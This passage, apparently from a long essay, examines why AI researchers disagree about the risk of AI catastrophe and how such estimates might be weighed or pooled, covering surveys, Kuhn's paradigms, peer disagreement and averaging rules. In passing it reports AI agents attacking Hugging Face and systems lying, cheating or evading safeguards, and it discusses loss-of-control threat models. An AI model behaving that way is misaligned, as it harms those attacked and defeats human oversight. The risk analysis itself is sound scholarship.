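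This is evidence against a strong version of incommensurability. If the two sides were using the same words in different senses, as chemists once did with "compound", more of the root divergences would probably be about definitions. But the method may be poor at detecting such differences. Guests left 39.7 percent of their definitions unstated, and the models had to guess them. LeCun and Yampolskiy might also mean different things by "control", which a model could misclassify as a disagreement about causes. Two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers, which reduces the risk of such errors but doesn't eliminate it. Podcast guests are also not a sample of researchers, and what they say to a host may differ from their private reasons.

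The study fits a milder version of the paradigm explanation fairly well. Kuhn's disciplinary matrix includes models of how things work, and causal beliefs are models of this kind. The disagreement would then be about substance, and each side could state it in words the other understands. This matches what happened when the teams behind *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" met.

### Wording, selection and incentives

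The wording of a question can greatly change experts' answers without any difference in paradigm. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to justify, and Portfolio reports that AI Impacts is not sure why it is so large. The same community answered both questions, so the gap can't come from rival schools. Given how unsettled researchers are about the date, their estimates of extinction risk are probably not much firmer.

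People also answer different questions when they seem to be answering the same one. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio mentions, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. A researcher can think that AI has a 10 percent chance of ending civilisation and still worry more about misinformation, because it is already here. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 percent wanted AI to develop more slowly than it does now and another 34 percent wanted it to develop faster, although half had put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more. Many of those who see a serious risk apparently don't want to slow down, so these two views, too, are less closely linked than the public debate suggests.

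Risk estimates depend heavily on who is sampled. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed people who came to an event on AI risk at Harvard. Before the event began, their median estimate was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023. The attendees had chosen to come, but they also answered more than two years later and were asked a slightly different question. Selection affects expert samples too. Participants in the MIT study needed two years in a role such as a job at an AI laboratory or safety organisation, or at least three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. People who think the subject is overblown are unlikely to have contributed that much research to it.

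Selection can also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what AI can do, because pessimists about the technology would have chosen other fields. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which have been publishing less. Nobody knows how the 90 percent who didn't reply would have answered.

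A selection effect can look much like a paradigm. If worried people go into AI safety and relaxed people go into product development, the two groups will hold different sets of beliefs and read different things, even if nothing they learned at work changed their risk estimates. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to ask students for their estimates before they choose a field and again several years later. Field's survey couldn't do this because it questioned everyone in a single short session.

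The remaining explanation is financial interest, since people whose income depends on building AI have a reason to believe that it is safe. But some of the highest estimates come from inside the industry. Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI, has published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of human extinction at 10 percent or more, which he calls absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, compares it to a coin toss. Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and acknowledges that they aren't representative, so the interviews show only that being paid by an AI company doesn't guarantee a low estimate.

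Critics of the industry sometimes propose the opposite incentive, that frightening predictions make a company's product sound powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's viewers that they should be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. She is right, but viewers can't tell from this whether to adjust her estimate up or down. Incentives could explain both high and low estimates, so the explanation needs an independent measure of who gains from which estimate, and none of these surveys has one.

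### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun are a hard case for explaining risk estimates by paradigms, because if any researchers share exemplars, they do. They shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, and in 2015 they wrote a review of the field together. LeCun worked in Hinton's laboratory as a young researcher and led the work on a 1989 neural network. Hinton's group later followed that network's design in building AlexNet.

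Hinton, Bengio and LeCun nonetheless disagree widely about risk. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). He added that nobody knows how to estimate it. Bengio has compared the current course to Russian roulette with humanity. LeCun thinks people can manage the risks through gradual development and countermeasures.

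Hinton and Bengio became much more worried around 2023, when language models improved faster than they had expected. They had not given up deep learning, so their estimates changed while their technical paradigm stayed the same. LeCun had seen the same models and was not persuaded. The disagreement among the three must therefore come from something that training in machine learning does not settle.

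The paradigm explanation requires a research tradition to shape its members' risk estimates. Hinton and Bengio don't fit this explanation, even if the relevant paradigm is a school of AI safety they have joined rather than machine learning. Bengio has moved much of his research to safety, but both men became alarmed before they began their new research.

Kuhn would not have found the case especially surprising. A paradigm settles the questions that a community knows how to turn into puzzles, and whether AI will destroy humanity has never been a puzzle in machine learning. Kuhn also allowed that scientists with the same values can apply them differently where the evidence doesn't decide. The AI Impacts surveys show the same pattern on a larger scale, with risk estimates ranging from 0 to 100 percent among thousands of people who publish at the same conferences and agree about what counts as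 a better result.

The lack of a paradigm for this question therefore explains the spread of estimates better than a clash between several paradigms does. Researchers have no solved case of a new technology that threatened to end humanity, no agreed way to derive a probability from a model's behaviour, and no outcome that would show who was right in time to be useful. Differences in priors, temperament and wording can therefore affect their estimates a great deal. Rival schools may still add to the spread. The sharpest differences in Field's data are between safety researchers and everyone else, though they are based on about seven people.

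### After the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and over the following weeks other developers disclosed similar incidents. These events were an unplanned test of whether evidence can bring the two sides together. If it can, their risk estimates should have moved.

Expert views may have changed after the attack, but the surveys were badly timed to detect it. AI Impacts collected its answers nineteen months before the attack and published them two months after it. The Institute's panel finished in June. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October, and Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. Nearly 40 percent wanted the most advanced AI to develop more slowly. 30.4 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk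 to humanity within five years, and another 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible. The 40 percent is hard to compare with the 34 percent who wanted slower progress in December 2024, because the samples and questions were different, and with 103 people a six-point difference could easily be chance.

Some individuals have changed their tone. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, whose expectation of gradual progress did much to shape prosaic alignment, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". If this is a real change, it came from someone who was already fairly worried. He also made the statement in a week when an Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest, so it is hard to attribute it to the attack alone.

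People who predicted disaster had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, but the incidents brought their fears to public attention, according to a Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article on Insider.gr. But the normal technology camp and those who expect misaligned superintelligence still each explained the attack in the way their own account of AI would suggest, which is the third prediction of a paradigm explanation. Showing that the attack changed nobody's risk estimate would require estimates from the same people before and after it.

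The Institute could get them by asking the same panel its June questions again. We can't use the adversarial collaboration to predict what they would show, because its figure of about 5 percent averages over a positive and a negative finding, and its participants were not forecasting an attack like this one.

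## Whether estimates from a field without a paradigm deserve less weight

If AI safety has no mature paradigm, one response is to discount its members' risk estimates, that is, to give them less weight than estimates from an established science. The argument for doing so has four steps:

1. Without a paradigm, researchers have no shared standards.
2. Without shared standards, they cannot correct one another.
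3. Estimates that nobody can correct are unreliable.
4. Unreliable estimates deserve little weight.

The first step is false in general, since machine learning researchers agreed on how to score programs about 25 years before they agreed on a method. But it is nearly true for catastrophic risk, because researchers have no agreed way to get from evidence to a probability.

The second step is too strong. Opponents can still catch each other's mistakes in facts, arithmetic and wording, as the *AI 2027* and "AI as Normal Technology" teams did with the term AGI. People find it much harder to correct one another's starting assumptions, which seem to account for much of the disagreement about risk.

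### What makes an estimate reliable

The third step depends on what makes estimates reliable in other fields, and a paradigm alone does not make them reliable. Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents had once been joined and had drifted apart, citing matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. Geologists shared training and methods throughout the debate, yet most rejected the idea for about half a century, partly because Wegener had no plausible account of what moved the continents. They changed their minds only in the 1960s, after new evidence from the sea floor. One could object that geology got its first real paradigm only when it accepted that continents move.

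Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the earth is a clearer case, because nineteenth-century physics certainly had a paradigm. In 1862 he used the theory of heat flow to calculate that the earth had been cooling from a molten state for between 20 and 400 million years. He later favoured the lower end. The earth is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin had assumed that heat moves through the earth's interior only by conduction, and nobody yet knew about radioactivity.

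A field can produce reliable estimates without a paradigm. Life insurers in the eighteenth century based their premiums on tables of deaths, although doctors had no agreed theory of disease. Superforecasters predict elections and wars without an agreed theory of politics. In both cases people could compare many predictions with what happened and adjust their methods.

People therefore have at least two ways to earn trust in a probability. They can have a record of success on similar questions, or derive the number from a theory that has passed tests elsewhere, as astronomers did when they calculated the chance that an asteroid would hit the earth. Nobody estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe can do either. The third step is therefore right about these estimates, but the reason is that researchers lack feedback and a tested theory. If they all joined the same school, their estimates would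 probably move closer together without becoming more reliable.

### What remains after the discount

A person who ignores every expert still needs some view of the risk. If we give less weight to an expert's estimate of 50 percent, we should move back towards whatever we believed before hearing it, which need not be close to zero.

The discount also applies to very low estimates. LeCun's estimate of less than 1 percent means he is over 99 percent sure there will be no catastrophe, which is a strong claim about systems nobody has built. Sceptics can answer that most predicted disasters never happen, so a low estimate is the natural starting point. The discount doesn't affect this argument, because it requires no special knowledge of AI. But the argument's strength depends on which past events we compare AI with. New technologies have never wiped out humanity, but more capable species have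 often displaced less capable ones, and there is no agreed way to choose between these comparisons.

*Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a forum post, recommends dismissing long-range forecasts with low confidence scores. If the scores come from the forecasters themselves, this rule would exclude everyone who admits being unsure and keep Yampolskiy, who is 99 percent sure of disaster.

### What a layperson can check

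Some experts are more reliable than others, and a layperson might do better to look for those than to discount them all. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice could justifiably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and the number of other experts who agree with each.

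Novices usually can't judge the technical premises of an argument, but Goldman thinks they can sometimes see that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections unanswered, and can reasonably take this as a sign of greater expertise. This sign is less useful for AI risk, where Narayanan and Kapoor and their opponents have answered each other at length.

Counting experts works only if they are at least partly independent. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru believes, their agreement adds nothing. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Suppose one expert believes a claim and a second expert then agrees. We should multiply the odds of the claim by an extra factor:

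extra factor = P(second agrees | first believes it and it is true) / P(second agrees | first believes it and it is false)

If the second expert would agree with the first 80 percent of the time whether or not the claim is true, their agreement multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.8/0.8 = 1, so we learn nothing from it. If they would agree 80 percent of the time when the claim is true but only 40 percent when it is false, their agreement doubles the odds. This could be the case if they did a separate experiment or looked hard for flaws in the first expert's reasons.

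Other philosophers think Goldman gives too little weight to how many experts agree. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general and that the formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Scientists who divide up the work also depend on one another's results, yet they may be more trustworthy as a group than if each worked alone. But the dispute matters most when nearly all experts agree, which is not the case for AI risk.

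Credentials can mislead here. A Turing Award shows that other computer scientists admire a person's work on neural networks, but it is only weak evidence that the person can forecast what such networks will do to society. Bias from experts' interests is also hard to detect. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs that found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations but only 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. Detecting a bias like this requires many studies of similar questions with different sponsors, and no such set exists for forecasts of extinction.

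Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. Most people today can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there can look up and see who was right. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk this way, because extinction would leave no one to check it, and survival wouldn't show that a forecaster who said 10 percent was wrong. But novices can check the same forecasters' predictions about what AI systems will be able to do next year. A good record on those deserves some credit, though forecasting what a system can do is a different task from forecasting whether people will lose control of it.

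### Disagreement between equals

The experts themselves have to decide how far to change their minds when someone equally qualified disagrees. Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are equally well informed about it and equally likely to judge it correctly.

The philosopher David Christensen gives an example in which friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and another gets $45. Christensen defends the conciliatory view, which holds that both should become much less confident because each has good evidence of having made a mistake. On the steadfast view, a person who has reasoned correctly may sometimes stay confident, because the original evidence still supports the answer.

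The friends at the restaurant accept the same rules of arithmetic and can check the sum on a phone. Experts on AI risk have no such check, and it is unclear whether people without shared standards are peers at all. Adam Elga, who also defends the conciliatory view, illustrated this difficulty with abortion. Two people who disagree about abortion usually disagree about many related moral questions too, so each already thinks the other is often wrong about them and not a peer. Yampolskiy and LeCun could each reject the other as a peer for the same reason, since they disagree about much more than their final estimates of the risk.

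Letting people use the disputed beliefs to disqualify their critics is too lenient, because members of any school could dismiss all the others in the same way. Christensen wants people to judge an opponent's competence without relying on the reasoning in dispute. Judged by their training and the time they have spent on the subject, Hinton and LeCun look like peers, so neither has much right to be very confident about the risk.

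Few participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration behaved as conciliationists would recommend, since eight weeks of argument barely moved either group's median. They may have been stubborn, or they may have concluded that their opponents were worse judges of the question. A layperson with no view of the matter can't remain steadfast in one. Fileva (2022) argues in *What Do Experts Know?* that when experts contradict each other, laypeople should treat what they hear as expert opinion at best, not expert knowledge. One of the experts may know the answer, but a layperson can't tell which.

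Fileva also warns that experts' advice often includes judgments outside their expertise. Epidemiologists who recommended lockdowns in 2020 had to weigh infections against loneliness and lost income, which they were not trained to do. An AI researcher who concludes from a 10 percent risk that we should stop has made a similar judgment about how much danger is worth accepting for the benefits of AI. A reader could respect the researcher's estimate and still reject the conclusion.

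### Why rational scientists differ

Kuhn thought scientists could disagree about theories without anyone being irrational. His 1973 lecture *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* lists five standards for a good theory: accuracy, consistency with itself and with other accepted theories, broad scope, simplicity, and fruitfulness in leading to new findings. Scientists share these standards, but the standards are imprecise and can conflict. The oxygen theory of combustion explained why substances gain or lose weight in chemical reactions. The older phlogiston theory barely addressed weight, but it explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do. Chemists had to decide which kind of accuracy mattered more, and they could reasonably disagree.

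AI researchers face similar choices. Those who care most about accuracy will prefer claims about current models, which they can test, while those who care most about scope will prefer a general theory of agents that would also cover systems nobody has built. Kuhn's argument implies that both groups can be rational, which undermines any case for giving their estimates less weight that assumes competent people would have agreed by now.

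Kuhn also saw a benefit in this variation. Most new theories turn out to be wrong, so a science would collapse if everyone rushed to adopt each one, but it would never have a revolution if nobody took a chance on them. When scientists apply shared values differently, some take the risk and others don't. Copernicus's astronomy was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it drastically, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. Kuhn says it might have been forgotten if nobody had found other reasons to back it in the meantime. D'Agostino (2005), in *Kuhn's Risk-Spreading Argument and the Organization of Scientific Communities*, considers this argument about spreading risk one of Kuhn's most profound and regrets that people have neglected it.

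The argument supports funding several schools of AI safety, but it doesn't make their risk estimates more accurate. A researcher can sensibly spend a career on an idea with a one in ten chance of being right, because others are working on the alternatives. A government deciding whether to allow a particular system can't hedge in the same way. The arrangement could also bias the estimates, since people who have staked their careers on an idea tend to become surer of it than the evidence warrants.

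### When agreement would mean something

If disagreement is a reason to discount estimates, agreement should be a reason to trust them, but only if it arose in the right way. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), argues that a consensus is probably based on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He proposes three conditions. The people who agree must share formal methods, standards of evidence and a basic picture of the subject, which he calls social calibration. Several kinds of evidence must appear to support the same conclusion. And the group must be socially diverse, so that a shared interest or prejudice is unlikely to explain the agreement.

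Each condition rules out a familiar kind of false consensus. At the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, delegates agreed on a document by leaving terms such as "family planning" open to different interpretations. In 1956, leading American geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses when they signed a joint report on atomic radiation. They worried that physicists would otherwise take over the subject, and they thought the public could not cope with uncertainty.

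Miller takes the first condition largely from Kuhn's account of the disciplinary matrix, but he doesn't require a single paradigm. Researchers in different paradigms can share standards of evidence, such as the rules of statistics. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all use the same mathematics, and Miller thinks their consensus on the theory's observable results can count as knowledge. The rival schools of AI safety could therefore reach a trustworthy agreement about some risks while still disagreeing about what intelligence is.

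AI experts have not yet agreed on an estimate of the risk of catastrophe. In 2023 more than 300 AI scientists signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This shows that concern is widespread, but people could sign without agreeing on the size or cause of the risk. Agreement on a low estimate could also be misleading. If safety staff at all the large AI companies came to estimate the risk at 1 percent, they might well be using the same standards, but they would also all have a stake in the estimate being low.

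### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case against using these numbers in policy in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say a forecaster might justify a probability by counting similar past events, deriving it from a theory, or relying on personal judgment. They think AI catastrophe has no suitable set of past events and no adequate theory, which leaves only judgment, and they accuse forecasters of disguising speculation through "pseudo-quantification". They accept that waiting for concrete evidence of an existential risk could mean waiting too long. But they argue that governments have to set priorities and, for example, spend little on preventing an alien invasion.

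Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They also say severe restrictions on AI are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. One reader objected that people who can't estimate the risk can't be confident that restrictions would make it worse. This is a good objection. A policy that works across a range of estimates should also be adequate at the high end, but audits that are sensible for a 1 percent risk may be far too weak for a 30 percent one.

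In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied to the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. She argued that probabilities can be useful for policy even when they concern unique events. In her view, they let people see who consistently predicts AI progress accurately, and they complement scenarios and qualitative predictions.

Hickman is right that numbers make opinions easier to compare. Two advisers who both call a catastrophe "unlikely" might mean 1 percent and 30 percent. Governments already act on judgments about unique events, such as whether a rival country will start a war, and removing the number from a judgment doesn't make it better founded. But the accountability she describes depends on forecasts that people can check soon, so it applies only weakly to forecasts of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor have the better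 case against using a single estimate to justify a drastic law, because citizens who reject the estimate can't check it.

Some people who fear AI catastrophe still sympathise with Narayanan and Kapoor's caution. A 2026 post from the newsletter Planned Obsolescence compares science with a court, which excludes rumours even though some are true. Its author strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the risk itself, but suspects that governments with looser scientific standards would be more likely to ban vaccines than to regulate AI well. But strict standards take time to meet. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much human carbon dioxide emissions could warm the planet, about eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus.

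Arrhenius shows that a speculative estimate can be right, but we remember him because his was, so his case doesn't show how often such estimates are right. He also expected the carbon dioxide to take thousands of years to build up, so a reader in 1896 would have been right to trust his mechanism but not his timing. A reader of AI forecasts might likewise give more weight to an argument about how control could fail than to the probability attached to it.

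The post still expresses hope that scientists can agree on enough to support technical standards in time. Researchers now have AI systems to test, and have recorded thousands of examples of them lying, cheating or evading safeguards. Such evidence would supply some of the feedback that risk estimates lack, although a series of small failures may not show how likely a very large one is.

### Deferring to the spread of opinion

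Another response is epistemic modesty, which means giving experts' opinions a lot of weight relative to one's own reading of the arguments. In the post *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, a doctoral student working on the subject gives two reasons for it. Many people who are at least as clever and have thought about AI for longer disagree with the student's view, and that view keeps changing depending on what the student read last.

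The student puts the chance of human-level AI within 10 to 40 years at between 5 and 95 percent, and the chance that it would then cause a permanent catastrophe at between 0.1 and 95 percent. Multiplying these gives an overall chance of between 0.005 and about 90 percent. Almost any estimate in the debate falls within that range, so the range reflects the state of opinion but is little help to anyone who has to make a decision.

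Modesty also requires deciding whom to defer to. Safety researchers chose the field because they were worried, while many other AI researchers have never considered the arguments carefully. The student gives most weight to people who know the subject, have considered the opposing case, and disagree with their close colleagues. Someone at MIRI who agrees with Yudkowsky would change the student's mind very little, which is Goldman's point about independence. The student also looks for points that one side quietly concedes. This seems a better use of experts than counting them, because a concession usually weakens the speaker's own case.

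Modesty is less useful if everyone practises it, because each expert's published estimate then already reflects other experts' views. Hinton has said that his own estimate is above 50 percent but that he gives a lower figure, 10 to 20 percent, to allow for colleagues who think the risk is smaller. That is reasonable for him, but people who then defer to his published figure are partly deferring to those colleagues a second time. How to combine estimates that depend on one another is a separate problem.

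### The alchemy argument

In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw almost the opposite lesson from the disagreement. They treat it as a sign that AI is an immature field, in a state like alchemy. They argue that experts in a mature technical field don't disagree this much about how a machine works. Nearly every scientist on the Manhattan Project, they say, would have agreed that a global thermonuclear war could be catastrophic.

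Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that a field's immaturity is usually reassuring. While physicists were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, they were nowhere near building an atomic bomb, because a bomb requires detailed understanding. But AI developers train systems whose inner workings they don't understand, so their systems can become more powerful while the experts are still arguing. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that disagreement doesn't establish their thesis, and tell readers to evaluate the arguments for themselves.

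The comparison with the Manhattan Project would be fairer if it concerned whether the device might behave unexpectedly. Physicists on the project did worry that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They calculated that it could not, using a theory of nuclear reactions they all accepted. This comparison also helps Yudkowsky and Soares, since AI researchers have no accepted theory for an equivalent calculation.

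How much the disagreement should change anyone's estimate depends on how likely it would be if the risk were high and how likely if the risk were low. Suppose experts disagree widely in 90 percent of immature fields and 10 percent of mature ones. Suppose also that AI would be immature with probability 90 percent if the risk were high and 80 percent if it were low. Then:

P(disagreement | high risk) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

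P(disagreement | low risk) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The ratio is about 1.1, which would raise a 10 percent estimate that the risk is high to only about 11 percent. If AI had only a 30 percent chance of being immature when the risk is low, the second figure would fall to 0.34, the ratio would rise to 2.4, and the same estimate would rise to about 21 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement should raise the estimate much only if immaturity is closely tied to danger. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is, because they believe nobody can safely build a superintelligence without understanding it. A person who doubts that claim will learn little about the risk from the disagreement.

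The calculation also assumes that experts would disagree equally often whether or not the danger is real. If a large danger would leave visible signs, those signs should have persuaded more of the sceptics, so their continued doubt is some evidence against it. If there were no danger, we would expect fewer eminent researchers to be alarmed. The present split gives more reason for worry than a consensus that AI is safe would, but less than a consensus that it is deadly.

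Disagreement about risk also probably doesn't show that AI research as a whole is immature, since machine learning has a paradigm, but it doesn't cover catastrophe. How often developers fail to predict what their own systems will do is a better sign of the kind of immaturity Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

Their advice to evaluate the arguments directly also has a drawback. *No Trespassing!* (2024), a paper on the problem Goldman raised, points out that philosophers have mostly turned to judging the experts because laypeople are badly placed to settle technical questions themselves. Laypeople are probably at less of a disadvantage on AI risk than on a question like the safety of a drug. Many of the central questions about AI risk, such as whether a system that behaves well on small jobs can be trusted with large ones, require little mathematics to understand, and no group of experts has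 yet shown that it can answer them reliably.

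## How to combine estimates from rival schools

A government that consults several experts about a risk often wants a single number. It can get one by pooling, which means combining the experts' probabilities with a mathematical rule. The choice of rule hardly matters when the experts nearly agree, but it can determine what the government does when they belong to rival schools and their estimates are far apart.

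Suppose school A puts the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century at 1 percent, and school B puts it at 30 percent. Suppose also that a government plans to restrict the most advanced AI systems if the chance is above 10 percent.

### Two kinds of average

The plain average of 1 and 30 percent is 15.5 percent, so the government imposes the restrictions.

The main alternative is to average the odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, which gives 1/99 for school A and 3/7 for school B. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product:

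pooled odds = √(1/99 × 3/7) ≈ 0.066

These odds give a probability of about 6.2 percent (0.066/1.066), so the government does nothing. The experts and their evidence are the same in both cases.

The two rules differ most in how they handle extreme estimates. If school A lowered its estimate from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, the plain average would fall only from 15.5 to 15 percent, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 6.2 to about 0.65 percent. The geometric mean's sensitivity is an advantage if school A has good reason to be so sure, but it also gives school A a great deal of influence if it is merely overconfident.

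Each rule also has a formal weakness. The plain average gives different results depending on whether new evidence is applied before or after averaging, and the order shouldn't matter. Suppose both schools learn something that doubles the odds of a catastrophe. If each school updates first, their estimates become about 2 and 46 percent, which average 24.1 percent. If the government instead takes the old average of 15.5 percent and doubles its odds, it gets 26.8 percent. The geometric mean of the odds gives 11.6 percent in either order.

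The geometric mean of odds can give a different result when an event is divided into parts. Suppose there are two kinds of catastrophe that can't both happen. School A gives each kind 0.5 percent, while school B gives one kind 29 percent and the other 1 percent. Pooling each kind separately and adding the results gives about 5 percent, but pooling the schools' totals of 1 and 30 percent gives 6.2 percent. The plain average is 15.5 percent either way.

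Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that the plain average has a procedural justification but not an epistemic one. It can represent a group's opinions fairly, but it may not make proper use of the information behind them. They think geometric averaging uses that information better if everyone has the same information, and they recommend multiplying the probabilities if each person has private information.

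Multiplying estimates can give startling results. Suppose both schools once thought a catastrophe had a 0.1 percent chance, and each then found separate evidence that raised its estimate to the current level. By Bayes' rule, someone who had all the evidence should multiply the two increases in the odds, which gives a chance of about 81 percent, far above either school's estimate. If both had started at 50 percent and reached the same current estimates, the calculation would give 0.4 percent. Rival schools of AI safety mostly read the same public evidence, so multiplying their estimates would count much of it twice.

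The plain average also has an epistemic justification. The forum post *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who hears 1 percent from one expert and 10 percent from another, and doesn't know which to trust. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be the one, the chance of the event is half of 1 percent plus half of 10 percent, or 5.5 percent. The same reasoning gives 15.5 percent for schools A and B.

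The better rule depends on why the experts disagree. If they accept the same general account but weigh the evidence differently, the geometric mean is attractive. It has usually been slightly more accurate than the plain average on world politics questions whose answers are now known. If the schools hold incompatible accounts, the plain average better describes an outsider's uncertainty. The disagreement between people who expect safeguards to hold and people who expect them to fail seems closer to this second case.

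### Who gets how much weight

Both rules can give one school more weight than the other. The table shows the pooled probability for three choices of weight.

| Rule | Equal weights | 80% of the weight on A | 80% of the weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 15.5% | 6.8% | 24.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.2% | 2.1% | 16.8% |

Both rules give less than 10 percent when school A gets 80 percent of the weight, and more than 10 percent when school B does. Deciding who counts as an expert therefore matters as much as choosing the rule. Researchers who weight every survey reply equally make this decision when they choose whom to invite.

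The median, which most surveys of AI risk report, can also depend on how many members of each school reply. Suppose 26 members of school A and 25 of school B reply, and everyone gives their school's estimate, which is 1 percent for A and 30 percent for B. The median is 1 percent. If one member of school A doesn't reply and one more member of school B does, the median rises to 30 percent.

A government might want to trust different schools on different questions, for example prosaic alignment researchers on how training affects a model, and Narayanan and Kapoor on how quickly companies adopt it. Dietrich and List point out that plain averaging can't in general allow this, because if an expert's weight varies from one event to another, the pooled probabilities may not add up as probabilities must.

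### How many experts a school is worth

Averaging estimates is useful because independent errors tend to cancel out. But members of a school have often learned from the same papers and adopted the same assumptions, so they are likely to err in the same direction. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a group of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

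The simplest case is easy to work out. Suppose *n* experts estimate the same quantity and the error of each has variance *σ*². If their errors are independent, the variance of their average is *σ*²/*n*. If the errors of every pair have correlation *r*, it is

*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

so the experts are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. For fifty members of one school with *r* = 0.6, this is 50/30.4, or about 1.6. A thousand members would still be worth less than 1.7.

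Now suppose there are two schools of 25, with a correlation of 0.6 inside each school and 0.1 between them. Each expert has 24 colleagues and 25 rivals, so the group is worth 50 / (1 + 24 × 0.6 + 25 × 0.1), or about 2.8 independent experts. Two people, one from each school, are worth 2/1.1, or about 1.8, which is more than 50 experts from a single school are worth.

Each estimate from the smaller school adds more information because its errors differ from the majority's, which is a reason to average within each school before combining schools. If 45 of the fifty experts belong to school A and five to school B, averaging everyone together is as informative as averaging about 1.9 independent experts. Averaging each school separately and then weighting the two averages equally raises that to about 2.7.

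The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate, that their errors average out to zero, and that they are estimating the same thing. All three assumptions are doubtful here. If people enter AI safety because they already fear a catastrophe, for example, the whole group may err in one direction, and surveying more of them will not correct this. If school A has only extinction in mind and school B includes a permanent loss of control, they are estimating different things. Nobody knows the correlations either, because measuring them requires comparing experts' answers with the truth, which is impossible for a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The figures of 0.6 and 0.1 are guesses, but almost any substantial correlation would greatly reduce the value of a large survey.

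### When an average is nobody's view

Some people think it is sometimes better not to combine experts' estimates. Keith (1996), a climate researcher, argues in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that an average across conflicting models may represent no one's view. Counting how many experts support each theory doesn't solve the problem, because the share who believe a theory is not the probability that it is true.

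Morgan and Keith (1995) interviewed sixteen American climate scientists for *Subjective judgements by climate experts*. Each scientist gave a probability distribution for how much the planet would warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Most of the distributions were wide and overlapped, but one scientist was nearly certain that there would be very little warming. An average of all sixteen would combine a broad hump over substantial warming with a narrow spike close to zero. The scientist who expected little warming would reject most of the hump, and the other fifteen would reject the spike.

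Likewise, neither school's account in the example implies a 15.5 percent chance of catastrophe. School A might say that people will keep control of AI because they can limit the power they give it, and school B that a sufficiently capable system will get around any limit. If school A is right, money may be better spent on preventing misuse and accidents. If school B is right, ordinary audits may achieve very little. A moderate policy chosen to suit 15.5 percent could therefore waste money if school A is right and give no protection if school B is.

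A defender of pooling can answer that the average represents the view of an outsider who thinks either school could be right and needs a probability to compare AI with other dangers. This justifies using the average for some decisions, but not for all. A patient whose two doctors make different diagnoses might average their estimates of the chance of dying when deciding whether to write a will, but shouldn't choose a treatment by combining half of each doctor's prescription.

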